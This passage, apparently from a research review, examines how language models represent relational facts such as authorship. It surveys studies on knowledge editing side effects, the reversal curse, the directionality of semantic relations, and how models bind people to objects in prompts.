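RETS protects the subject's other relations much better, but it does worse on rewordings and on other subjects, so the average of the four scores barely changes. Without the constraint, the score for other subjects fell to 35% in GPT-2 XL and 24% in GPT-J.

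This is roughly what we would expect if each method mainly strengthened one kind of association. An edit at the subject would raise $A(s, o)$, so the new object would also appear in answers about the subject's other relations. An edit at the relation would raise $B(r, o)$, so the new object would appear when the same relation is queried for other subjects. Neither method cleanly adds an entry $R(s, r, o)$ for one subject and one relation, though the constraint brings RETS closer to doing so.

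Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, also compared editing through the entity with editing through the relation. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) describes a version of ROME that edits through the relation, using a key that represents the relation instead of the subject. Both approaches are meant to change the same triple, so in principle they should have the same effect.

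When Wei and colleagues used ROME to edit facts through the relation, the edits passed practically all tests of relation knowledge but only 28% of tests of entity knowledge in GPT-2 XL and 31% in GPT-J. Edits through the entity passed practically all the entity tests, along with 96% of the relation tests in GPT-2 XL and 91% in GPT-J. In causal tracing, adding noise to the relation's words implicated attention and higher MLP layers, whereas earlier studies that added noise to the subject had implicated lower MLP layers.

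Wei and colleagues conclude that models store entities and relations separately. This fits the weight-grafting result that both the subject's position and the end of the prompt contribute to recall. But the editing scores don't establish separate storage, because an edit keyed to one position may not affect what the model computes at another, however the model stored the fact. The paper also doesn't explain how its entity and relation questions differ, so it is hard to tell what the failed edits left unchanged.

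### Whether the consequences change too

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether editing one fact changes the relations that depend on it and leaves the others intact. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, covers 54 relations. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should still name the same mother for Prince, but it should now also name Prince as the brother's sibling. Cohen and colleagues specified by hand which relations depend on which, so a legitimate consequence of an edit doesn't count as an unwanted side effect. They used only edits that had succeeded and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand.

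The table gives the percentage of correct answers in GPT-2 for ROME, MEMIT and MEND. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once by spreading the changes over several layers, and MEND trains a separate network to calculate the changes.

| Test | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated facts about the subject stay the same | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |
| Logical consequences change | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
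| Two-step questions about the new object (the profession of Prince's brother) | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Two-step questions that lead to the subject (the brother of the founder of Prince's record label) | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |

All three methods do badly on both halves, but not every failure is the kind of leak that association predicts. In a sample of 200 ROME failures in LLaMA 7B, the model declined to answer in 45%, for example by writing "unknown", and kept its old answer in about 21%. The remaining 35% or so were wrong objects or unrelated text. Models may also fail two-step questions because they have difficulty combining facts.

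Newer editing methods disturb fewer unrelated facts about the subject, but they are little better at updating the facts that follow from an edit. In tests on 100 edits to well-known entities, *SUIT* (2025) reports that AlphaEdit, a method designed to protect existing knowledge, kept 60% of unrelated facts about the subject, compared with 22% for MEMIT. On logical consequences, AlphaEdit scored 21% and MEMIT 19%. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) edited models with ROME and fine-tuning and found a gap of up to 24% between edited facts and the facts they imply. An edit can also disturb facts that have no logical connection to it. According to *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026), the overlap between the model's representations of two facts helps predict whether editing one will disturb the other.

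*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) indirectly tests the claim that edits leak into other relations because they are made at the subject, before the model has read the relation. Masked diffusion models fill in blanks using the words on both sides, so their state at the subject can depend on a relation named later. After edits, they kept 51 to 73% of unrelated facts about the subject, compared with 41 to 65% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The difference fits the claim, but each figure covers a different set of successful edits, so the comparison is weak.

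Negation is another way to tell a specific relation from an association, which should produce the same object with or without "not". Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, used negated prompts to test nine editing methods in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". On one dataset, Llama 3 edited with MEMIT produced the new object after 98% of plain prompts and 69% of negated ones.

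The researchers suspect that such edits tie the subject's last token to the new object and largely ignore the words in between. ROME's formula gives a reason to expect this, since the edit adds the same vector whether or not "not" follows the subject. But on another dataset, the same method produced the new object after 78% of plain prompts and only 6% of negated ones, so the words in between sometimes matter a great deal. A general weakness with negation may also be part of the problem, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

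### What an edit can reveal about the stored fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) make the strongest objection to inferring where a model stores facts from the success of edits, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. If ROME worked by changing the stored fact, it should work best at the layer where tracing finds that fact. They traced each of 652 facts in GPT-J and edited it at several layers. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

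ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers at others. They write that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so.

If an edit can succeed without changing the stored fact, its side effects on the subject's other relations may come from the edit alone. They are therefore much weaker evidence that the model fails to store those relations separately. This objection doesn't cast doubt on the side effects themselves, which researchers measured directly. It also doesn't refute the explanation in *Relation Also Knows*, because Hase and colleagues compared layers, not token positions. They accept that tracing helped reveal the importance of the subject's last token.

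Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that the old fact usually remains in the model after a ROME edit. They trained a single mask that sets about 10% of the weights in the matrix that ROME edits to zero. On 1,700 edits not used in training, the mask made the original object more probable than the new one 82% of the time in GPT-2 XL, 79% in LLaMA 3.2 and 68% in Qwen2.5 (where the mask removed 15% of the weights). Applying the mask during editing reduced ROME's success rate from 98% to 38%, with similar drops across relations.

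Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT add an unusually strong signal, which then outweighs the original fact in later attention layers. That would explain why related answers often fail to change. It would also explain why, in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Qwen2.5 gave the new object 93% of the time after MEMIT edits but answered "true" only 37% of the time when asked whether the same statement was true or false.

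Leaks also depend heavily on the editing method, even with the same model and facts. In the *Relation Also Knows* tests on GPT-J, the original answers to other questions still ranked above the new object 99% of the time after MEND edits, compared with 49% after ROME edits. MEND's edits carried over to only 51% of rewordings, so they may have been tied too closely to the prompt's wording. But the difference between the methods can't come from how GPT-J originally stored the facts.

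Cohen and colleagues also tested putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the model's weights. For well-known entities, LLaMA 7B then kept 78% of unrelated facts about the subject, compared with 21% after ROME edits, and got 57% of logical consequences right, compared with 22%. The model could therefore use a new fact much more specifically than ROME's edits allowed.

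An edit may therefore insert a generic association even where training stored a specific relation. This is more plausible because Zhang and colleagues found that simple recall and more flexible use of a fact can depend on different layers. Applying this to authorship is an inference, because these studies don't report authorship separately. If a ROME edit that made Austen the author of *Frankenstein* also made her the writer of its preface, the result would mostly reflect how ROME works. It would be better evidence of how the model represents authorship if the same error appeared after ordinary training on varied texts about Austen's authorship, but not when the prompt stated the new fact.

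## Direction and symmetry: from author to work and from work to author

A specific relation usually has a direction. The statement "Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*" becomes false if the two names are swapped. A model that stores this fact as a relation should therefore represent which is the writer and which is the work. We might also expect it to name Shelley when given the book, and the book when given Shelley.

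A relation is symmetric if it always holds both ways, as marriage does, and asymmetric if it never does, like "is the parent of". Every relation $r$ also has a converse, $r^{-1}$, which states the same fact from the other end:

$$(s, r, o)\ \text{is true exactly when}\ (o, r^{-1}, s)\ \text{is true}$$

The converse of "is the parent of" is "is the child of", and a symmetric relation is its own converse. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Is older than" is transitive, so if Godwin is older than Mary and Mary is older than her son, then Godwin is older than her son. "Is the parent of" isn't transitive, because a parent's parent is a grandparent. Authorship is asymmetric, and its converse is "was written by". Transitivity hardly applies to authorship, because a written work isn't itself an author.

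A co-occurrence count has no direction, since the number of documents that mention both Shelley and *Frankenstein* is the same whichever name comes first. But an association that a model learns by predicting the next word may run only from the earlier name to the later one. The order of the names is separate from the direction of the authorship relation, since "Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*" and "*Frankenstein* was written by Mary Shelley" state the same fact.

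### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether models that learn a fact in one order can recall it in the other. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, including some credited with creative works. One group of facts always began with the name ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"), and the other with the description ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne"). Each group had 30 facts, each written in 30 wordings. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers from the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters.

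| Order in training | Question in the same order (%) | Question in the opposite order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

Given the title "Abyssal Melodies", the model could name its composer, but it could not describe him when given his name. Barrington's name came before the description in training, and the model could not produce it when given the description. In one run, the correct name's average log-probability after the description was −10.47, compared with −10.28 for a random name from the same data, and 12 statistical tests across four model sizes found no difference. Adding a third group of facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences are reversible, didn't help. However, models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt.

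What the models learned followed the order of the text. This counts against both a symmetric association and a single abstract record of who composed what, which a model could look up by composer or by work. If training had simply tied Hawthorne to "Abyssal Melodies", either name should have made the other at least somewhat more likely. The direction of the relation can't explain the pattern, because "director of" and "composer of" both run from a person to a work, yet the two groups failed in opposite directions.

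A one-way record can still be specific. A library catalogue sorted only by title lists the author of every book but is nearly useless for finding everything by Mary Shelley. The relation hypothesis, defined earlier by the score $R(s, r, o)$, requires only that the answer depend on the subject and relation together, so a model can satisfy it without being able to find the subject from the object.

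Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named a parent 79% of the time but, given the 1,573 parents it had named, identified the child only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name him when asked who her son is. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in training, and GPT-4 may have learned to withhold information about private individuals.

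### Causes and remedies

The three-step account of recall by Geva and her colleagues suggests a cause. If early layers add information about the composer to the state at the title, they need not add information about the title to the state at the composer's name. Berglund and colleagues sketch the same idea in terms of training, where each update improves the prediction of the later name from the earlier one, regardless of whether the model will have to make the reverse prediction in the future.

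Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, work this out for a one-layer transformer. Take a single pair, $a$ and $b$, and collect the weights that link each name in a prompt to each possible answer:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} w_{aa} & w_{ab} \\ w_{ba} & w_{bb} \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $w_{ba}$ measures how strongly $a$ in the prompt supports $b$ as the answer. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises this weight, with Alice as $a$ and Bob as $b$. Ma and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the reverse weight $w_{ab}$ ends up no larger than the weights from $b$ to wrong answers, so the model does no better than chance at naming Bob's wife.

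Their remedy adds statements that contain no new facts, such as "The name of Bob is Bob", which raise $w_{aa}$ and $w_{bb}$. Among the matrices that fit the training data, gradient descent tends towards one with a small nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Suppose for simplicity that training fixes the other three weights at 1. The norm is then $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ if $w_{ab} = 0$ and 2 if $w_{ab} = 1$. Gradient descent therefore favours the matrix with the reverse link, so the model learns that link without seeing the reversed fact.

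In a real model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the remedy needed a different wording, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". Accuracy on 100 invented couples then rose from about zero to nearly 50%. It was almost 100% for one-token names but only 10% for three-token names, which is discouraging for authors and titles. The model also tended to learn a shortcut of repeating the name in the question, for example answering that Bob's wife was Bob. Both the proof and the experiment pair each person with exactly one other, while an author may have many books.

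Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trace the failure to names. They trained ordinary transformers on invented facts in which each entity had its own vector instead of a name made of tokens. After training on many facts in both directions, the models could reverse facts they had been trained on in only one, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.98, so the architecture itself doesn't prevent reversal.

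They suggest two reasons why real names cause trouble. A model reads an entity's name in its lower layers and predicts it in its upper layers, and nothing ensures that the two representations match. Entities with similar names also interfere with each other during training. If $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ and $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ are the patterns of neuron activity for entities $a$ and $b$, a training step with rate $\eta$ and loss $L$ changes the vector for $a$ by

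$$\Delta\mathbf{a} = -\eta\,\lVert\boldsymbol{\alpha}\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\mathbf{a}} \;-\; \eta\,(\boldsymbol{\alpha}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\beta})\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\mathbf{b}}$$

The first term is the intended change to $a$. The second is a change intended for $b$, which also affects $a$ in proportion to the overlap between the two patterns. Mary Shelley and Mary Wollstonecraft share a first name, so an update about one could disturb the representation of the other. In experiments with invented two-part names, the more entities shared each part, the worse the models did at reversal.

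Most other remedies train the model to predict whichever name comes first. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) train on each text twice, once as written and once with its words in reverse order but names left intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, reached about 80% accuracy on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%.

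In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked at what such training changes inside the model. They had models restore blanked-out parts of sentences, including sentences about Berglund's celebrities. Accuracy on reversed questions about the celebrities reached 86.4% in BERT-Large and 45.0% in Gemma 3 4B, but fell to zero in both when they never blanked out the entity that came first.

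Even the successful models seemed to store each fact separately in each direction. The internal state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse. A linear probe also couldn't distinguish between the step from a fact to its reverse and the step to an unrelated fact in Gemma, or to another fact about the same entity in BERT. These results fit separate storage, but the states were taken from the position where the model produces its answer. Because the two answers are different names, the states would probably be some distance apart even if both directions drew on a common record.

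Models that fill in blanks can also pass a reversal test through plain association. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, show that in a one-layer model of this kind, the support that a visible word $B$ at position $j$ gives to answer $A$ at position $i$ is

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

The attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ depends on the positions, but $Y_{A,B}$ doesn't. Restoring $A$ in front of "is $B$" therefore strengthens a link that also helps predict $A$ after "$B$ is". However, $Y_{A,B}$ doesn't encode how $A$ and $B$ are related. A model with only this term would favour "Mary Shelley" both after "William Godwin is the father of" and after "The father of William Godwin is". So a correct reversal is good evidence of a relation only if the model also rejects the same name in the wrong role.

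Larger diffusion models still fail many reversals, and the order of the names isn't the only reason. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on 1,513 facts of the form "A's parent is B", then on questions in the same form. They tested it with four questions:

| Question | Name given | Name wanted | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | A | B | 92.0 |
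| Whose child is A? | A | B | 24.5 |
| Whose parent is B? | B | A | 24.9 |
| Who is B's child? | B | A | 46.7 |

The second question gives and asks for the same names as the first, yet accuracy fell by nearly three quarters. The model evidently could not use the fact that "child" is the converse of "parent" here. Unfamiliar grammar may be part of the problem. The fourth question changes both the relation and the direction but keeps the pattern "Who is X's", and the model answered it more accurately than either question with "whose". The remedy from He and colleagues adds reversed facts and practice at naming the converse relation, but it raised the last three scores by only 1 to 4 points.

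According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), an edit can also change a model's answer in one direction without changing its answer to the reverse question. For example, a model edited to name Jane Austen as the author of *Frankenstein* might still omit the book from a list of her novels.

### Reversal in recent models

For facts in Wikipedia, the gap between the two directions is now modest. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 of these facts. They called a question direct if its answer comes second in the source text and reverse if it comes first. They counted only facts that a model could complete when given the preceding passage. Without reasoning, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse ones. With reasoning, the gap fell from 9 percentage points to 2.

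In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the association in both directions and have trouble only with recall. But a model could also answer the reverse questions using only the forward direction. If asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, with Oasis among the options, it could recall where each band first played and pick the match. Reasoning could help in the same way, by producing candidates for the model to check.

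The small gap also doesn't show that newer models have learned to reverse facts in general, because training documents other than Wikipedia may state the same facts in the opposite order. Testing for this general ability requires facts whose order in the training data is known.

### Direction in relations between words

Relations between word meanings are useful for studying direction because a dictionary supplies thousands of examples. "Animal" is a hypernym (a more general term) of "dog", and conversely, "dog" is a hyponym of "animal". Synonymy (same meaning) and antonymy (opposite meaning) are symmetric.

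In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) put 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations (synonymy, antonymy, hypernymy and hyponymy), plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, into neutral sentences such as "Consider dog and animal together". They trained linear probes on the hidden states of Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B to identify the relation. At its best layer, the probe on Llama correctly classified 98% of antonyms, 84% of hyponyms, 75% of hypernyms and 74% of synonyms. The similarity of the two words' vectors, a natural measure of association, barely distinguished synonyms from antonyms.

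To test direction, they swapped the words in each pair and expected the opposite label. Accuracy in Llama fell from 88% to 81% for hypernymy and from 89% to 65% for hyponymy, with similar gaps in the smaller models. A probe that ignored word order would give a pair the same label both ways, so at any one layer its accuracies on the original and swapped pairs could add up to at most 100%. Llama's add up to 169% and 154%, which suggests that its states encode direction, though unevenly. It's less clear which direction is weaker, because "dog" followed by "animal" is hypernymy in the paper's list of examples, but the opposite order is hypernymy in its description of the swap test.

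Diera and Scherp then used sparse autoencoders to find the features that mattered most to each probe, 256 per relation in Llama. Adding a relation's features to the states of unrelated pairs raised the share that the probe assigned to that relation by 66 to 79 percentage points. Removing them from genuine examples changed the probe's answer less often:

| Relation | Shift after adding features (points) | Answers lost after removing features (%) |
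|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 79 | 62 |
| Hyponymy | 75 | 41 |
| Hypernymy | 69 | 35 |
| Synonymy | 66 | 24 |

The researchers infer that hypernymy is spread over many redundant features while hyponymy depends on a compact set, although 35% and 41% are not far apart. The effects were minimal in GPT-2 and small and unstable in Pythia. All of these effects are on the probe, and the researchers chose the features by the weight the probe gave them, so the patching doesn't show that Llama uses these features when it writes about dogs and animals.

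Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, set a harder test. They took the two nouns from different sentences, so the model never processed them together, and kept the words in the test pairs out of the probe's training. They also added two relations, from a part to its whole and from a whole to its part. Their probe scores relation $r$ between words with vectors $\mathbf{e}_w$ and $\mathbf{e}_v$ as

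$$z_r(w, v) = \mathbf{e}_w^{\top} W_r\,\mathbf{e}_v$$

and picks the relation with the highest score. If $W_r$ were the identity matrix, the score would be the dot product of the two vectors, a measure of similarity with no direction. Direction requires a matrix that differs from its transpose. Take $\mathbf{e}_w = (1, 0)$, $\mathbf{e}_v = (0, 1)$ and

$$W_r = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

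The score is 1 for $(w, v)$ and 0 for $(v, w)$. Transposing $W_r$ swaps the two scores, which is correct for the converse relation.

Cao and colleagues measured predictability, direction and transitivity. Predictability is the probe's F1 score for a relation. Direction is the share of pairs for which the probe predicts the right relation and, when the pair is reversed, its converse. For transitivity, they trained the probe only on direct steps, such as robin to bird and bird to animal, and tested it on longer ones, such as robin to animal. They subtracted the score of a probe trained on random vectors from each score. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, the best overall of the three language models.

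| Relation | Predictability | Direction | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Hyponymy | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Holonymy (the whole) | 0.27 | 0.07 | – |
| Meronymy (the part) | 0.21 | 0.07 | – |
| Antonymy | 0.15 | 0.05 | – |
| Synonymy | 0.10 | 0.02 | – |

Llama's states contain more information about whether two words stand in a part–whole relation than the direction scores alone indicate, but the probe rarely classified both orders of a pair correctly. Transitivity weakened with distance and fell below the random control at nine steps. ModernBERT, which fills in blanks, and LLaDA scored lower on most measures.

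The models also differed in whether this information came from the word or its sentence. Llama's predictability score for hypernymy fell by 0.17 without the word and by 0.06 without the correct context. LLaDA's score fell by 0.12 and 0.17, and ModernBERT also depended more on context. On the longer hypernymy chains, all three relied more on the word.

These scores are far below Diera and Scherp's, even for the same Llama model. The tasks differ in several ways, including the mix of relations and the choice of layer. Cao and colleagues' main results use only the last layer, where a state may reflect the next word more than the current one. But a model that reads "dog" and "animal" in one sentence can also compare them while processing it. Much of the relation may arise from that comparison rather than from the positions of the two words' vectors.

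### From words to named entities

Cao and colleagues excluded named entities because interpreting them takes encyclopaedic knowledge, and this limits what their results imply for authorship. Someone who knows what "dog" and "animal" mean can work out which is more general without having seen the pair before, but can't work out from the names "Mary Shelley" and "Frankenstein" that she wrote it. A probe can therefore generalise to new word pairs, whereas a model has to learn each work's author separately. The weak transitivity scores have no counterpart in authorship. A probe could also get the direction of authorship right just by distinguishing people from books, so dedication would again be a fairer test.

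Counting a pair as correct only if both orders are right does carry over, as does the need for a control with random vectors. Researchers could apply both to invented authors, teaching a model some books with the title first and others with the author first. Asking for the author given the work, and the work given the author, would measure recall in each direction, and wrong-role questions would show whether any success came from a link without roles.

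A model's training data probably contains both "Mary Shelley's Frankenstein" and "Frankenstein by Mary Shelley" many times, so the model could answer in both directions from two separately learned entries. If an obscure novel appears only in lists sorted by author, a model might name the novel when asked about the writer but fail to name the writer when given the title.

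## Preference and enjoyment compared with authorship

"Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*" and "Anna enjoyed *Frankenstein*" each connect a person to the same book, so a model can't tell the two relations apart by the types of their entities. They differ in other ways:

| | Wrote | Enjoyed |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A finished event that nothing later can undo | A state that can change on a second reading |
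| People per book | Usually one | Any number |
| The person's part | Makes the book | Reacts to the book |
| Degree | None | Mild or strong, positive or negative |
| Where a model usually finds it | Training text | The prompt |

Some of these differences affect how researchers can test for the relation. Most of the tests for authorship assume that a question has one right answer. "Who enjoyed *Frankenstein*?" has far too many, unless a prompt supplies a short list of readers. A fact about enjoyment also needs more than a yes or no. One could write it as a number that depends on the reader, the work and the time $t$:

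$$e(\text{Anna}, \text{Frankenstein}, t) \in [-1, 1]$$

Enjoyment is scored here from −1 (intense dislike) to 1 (intense enjoyment). Negation also works differently for enjoyment and authorship. "Anna didn't enjoy *Frankenstein*" suggests that she read the book and disliked it, whereas "Anna didn't write *Frankenstein*" leaves open whether she has any connection with it.

The third row concerns thematic roles, the parts that people and things play in an event. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested a related distinction, between the one who acts and the one acted on, in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. It compared the hidden states for sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" with those for a passive version that keeps the roles and an active version that reverses them. Human ratings of similarity depended on who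 did what to whom. The similarity of the models' hidden states depended mostly on whether the sentences had the same grammar, although some attention heads captured the roles regardless of grammar. Denning and colleagues conclude that models can extract roles, but that roles influence their representations less than they influence human judgments.

Entity types are enough to identify which is the book and which is the person. Distinguishing a person who wrote a book from a person who reacted to it is harder, and the experiment didn't test this.

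### What models learn about readers in general

The training text doesn't mention Anna, but much of it discusses what other readers like. In *What does BERT know about books, movies and music?*, Penha and Hauff (2020) tested how much of this information BERT had learned. BERT is an early language model that predicts missing words. They distinguished knowledge of a work's content from knowledge of which works the same people like.

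BERT did better on content than on taste. Given a book review and two titles, it chose the right title about 80% of the time. To test taste, Penha and Hauff took pairs of works that the same people had often rated, and checked whether BERT favoured a sentence recommending *Reservoir Dogs* to people who liked *Pulp Fiction* over one recommending a film that few of the same people had rated. BERT chose correctly about 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

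They also fine-tuned BERT to recommend works in conversation. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.81 when it had to pick the right reply from ordinary alternatives, but only 0.06 when the alternatives were replies recommending random works. It had apparently learned to recognise a suitable reply mostly from features other than the work being recommended.

BERT is tiny by current standards, so these scores are weak evidence of what today's models have learned. But the same kind of knowledge would have the same limitation in any model. "People who like this also like that" is an association between two works. It could help a model predict that Anna would enjoy *Dracula* from the fact that she enjoyed *Frankenstein*, but the model would have to get that fact from somewhere else.

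### Linking people and works in a prompt

Suppose a prompt states that Anna enjoyed *Frankenstein* and Ben enjoyed *Dracula*, then asks who enjoyed *Dracula*. Both readers are in the prompt, so the model must track which reader enjoyed which book, a task researchers call binding.

One way a model can track which entities go together is by their position. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, gave Llama 2 7B lists that began, for example, "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". In the middle layers, they found a direction along which a box's hidden state shifted with its place in the list. When they moved the state for Box Z one step along this direction, the model answered that the box contained the stone. When they moved it two steps, the model answered with the third object, a map.

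Position alone isn't enough in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models combine it with two other kinds of information. To separate them, they copied the state at the last token of one prompt into another. Both prompts in this example list what four people love:

| Place in list | Prompt that receives the state | Prompt that supplies the state |
|---|---|---|
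| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |

The question in the receiving prompt is what Tim loves, and the question in the supplying prompt is what Ann loves. If the copied state represents "the second pair", the model should output "jam". If it represents "whatever goes with Ann", the output should be "ale". If it points directly to the answer already found, the output should be "pie".

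All three answers occurred in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. With 20 pairs in the list, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour of the model examined most closely, and the other two kinds of information mattered more. A formula combining all three kinds predicted the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement.

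None of the three depends on the verb. Every pair in such a list has the same relation, so a model could handle "Ann wrote", "Ann loves" and "Ann dropped" in the same way. Researchers have to vary the verb to find out whether it makes a difference.

### Facts located by their order of mention

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, did vary the verb, and found that a model's state after a question mainly indicates where in the prompt the relevant fact is. The experiments used lists of four facts, such as who eats what, followed by a question about one person. Let $\mathbf{h}_\ell(C, q)$ be the hidden state at layer $\ell$ at the end of list $C$ and question $q$. When the question changes from $q$ to $q'$, the state changes by

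$$\Delta_\ell(C; q \to q') = \mathbf{h}_\ell(C, q') - \mathbf{h}_\ell(C, q)$$

If $q_C(p)$ is the question about the fact in place $p$, the average of this change over many lists is

$$\mathbf{v}_\ell^{\,p \to p'} = \mathbb{E}_C\big[\Delta_\ell(C; q_C(p) \to q_C(p'))\big]$$

Zhou calls this the ordinal vector. The test is to add it to the state for a question about a list with new names and foods. If that list begins "Petra eats the buckwheat. Freya eats the amaranth", adding $\mathbf{v}^{1 \to 2}$ to the state for a question about Petra should produce the answer "amaranth". The table shows how often the model gave exactly the intended answer.

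| Change to the state | Qwen2.5 7B (%) | Gemma 3 4B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the ordinal vector | 84.1 | 53.9 | 36.2 |
| Adding a random vector of the same length | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Replacing it with the state for the intended question | 96.9 | 96.4 | 91.9 |

The vector therefore works best in Qwen. In Llama, it achieves well under half of the effect that changing this one state can produce. It was also less effective in short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences, where the rates were 44.5%, 42.4% and 14.0%.

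The vector represents the order of the facts, not the order of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In lists of this kind, vectors chosen by the order of the facts gave the intended answer in 65.3% of Qwen's cases, while vectors chosen by the order of the names never did.

The most relevant result for authorship and enjoyment comes from lists about six relations: what someone eats, owns or has visited, their job, the instrument they play and the sport they play. The ordinal vectors for these relations were nearly the same, with average cosine similarities between pairs of 0.79 to 0.96, where 1 means an identical direction. When rescaled to the right length, the "eats" vector worked almost as well on each of the other relations as that relation's own vector, within five percentage points. A vector that moves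 a question from Anna's favourite book to Ben's would presumably also move a question from the book Anna wrote to the book Ben wrote.

But this doesn't mean that the model ignores the verb's meaning. Suppose the state is a sum of a vector $\mathbf{c}_C$ for the list, a vector $\mathbf{a}_p$ for the place of the fact and a vector $\mathbf{m}_r$ for the meaning of the relation. Both questions about a list use the same verb, so subtracting one state from the other gives

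$$(\mathbf{c}_C + \mathbf{a}_{p'} + \mathbf{m}_r) - (\mathbf{c}_C + \mathbf{a}_p + \mathbf{m}_r) = \mathbf{a}_{p'} - \mathbf{a}_p$$

As Zhou notes, the verb's meaning cancels out, so the ordinal vectors for "wrote" and "enjoyed" would be identical even if the model represented the two meanings perfectly.

A different experiment changed the relation within a prompt. In this example, the question switches from what Alice eats to what she carries:

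| Place | Original order | Rearranged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice eats the apple | Alice eats the apple |
| 2 | Alice carries the pear | Bob carries the peach |
| 3 | Bob eats the plum | Alice carries the pear |
| 4 | Bob carries the peach | Bob eats the plum |

In the original order, the average change for this switch combines a move from place 1 to place 2 with the difference in meaning between "eats" and "carries". In the rearranged list, the pear is in place 3. The move from place 1 to place 3 has its own vector. In the original order, that vector comes from switching between what Alice eats and what Bob eats, without changing the verb.

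If the vectors mainly reflected the verb's meaning, the vector for switching "eats" to "carries" should still lead to the pear when the list is rearranged. In Qwen, such vectors gave the intended answer only 22.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for vectors chosen by place, so order of mention matters much more than meaning. Vectors recalculated for the rearranged lists, which include both the right places and the change of verb, did somewhat better, at 68.5%. In Gemma, the three figures were 5.5%, 19.9% and 41.5%. The verb may account for some of the large increase from 19.9% to 41.5%, but the increase could also arise because the vectors for each place depend partly on how the list is arranged. In Llama, even replacing the whole state rarely worked, so the test provides little evidence about that model.

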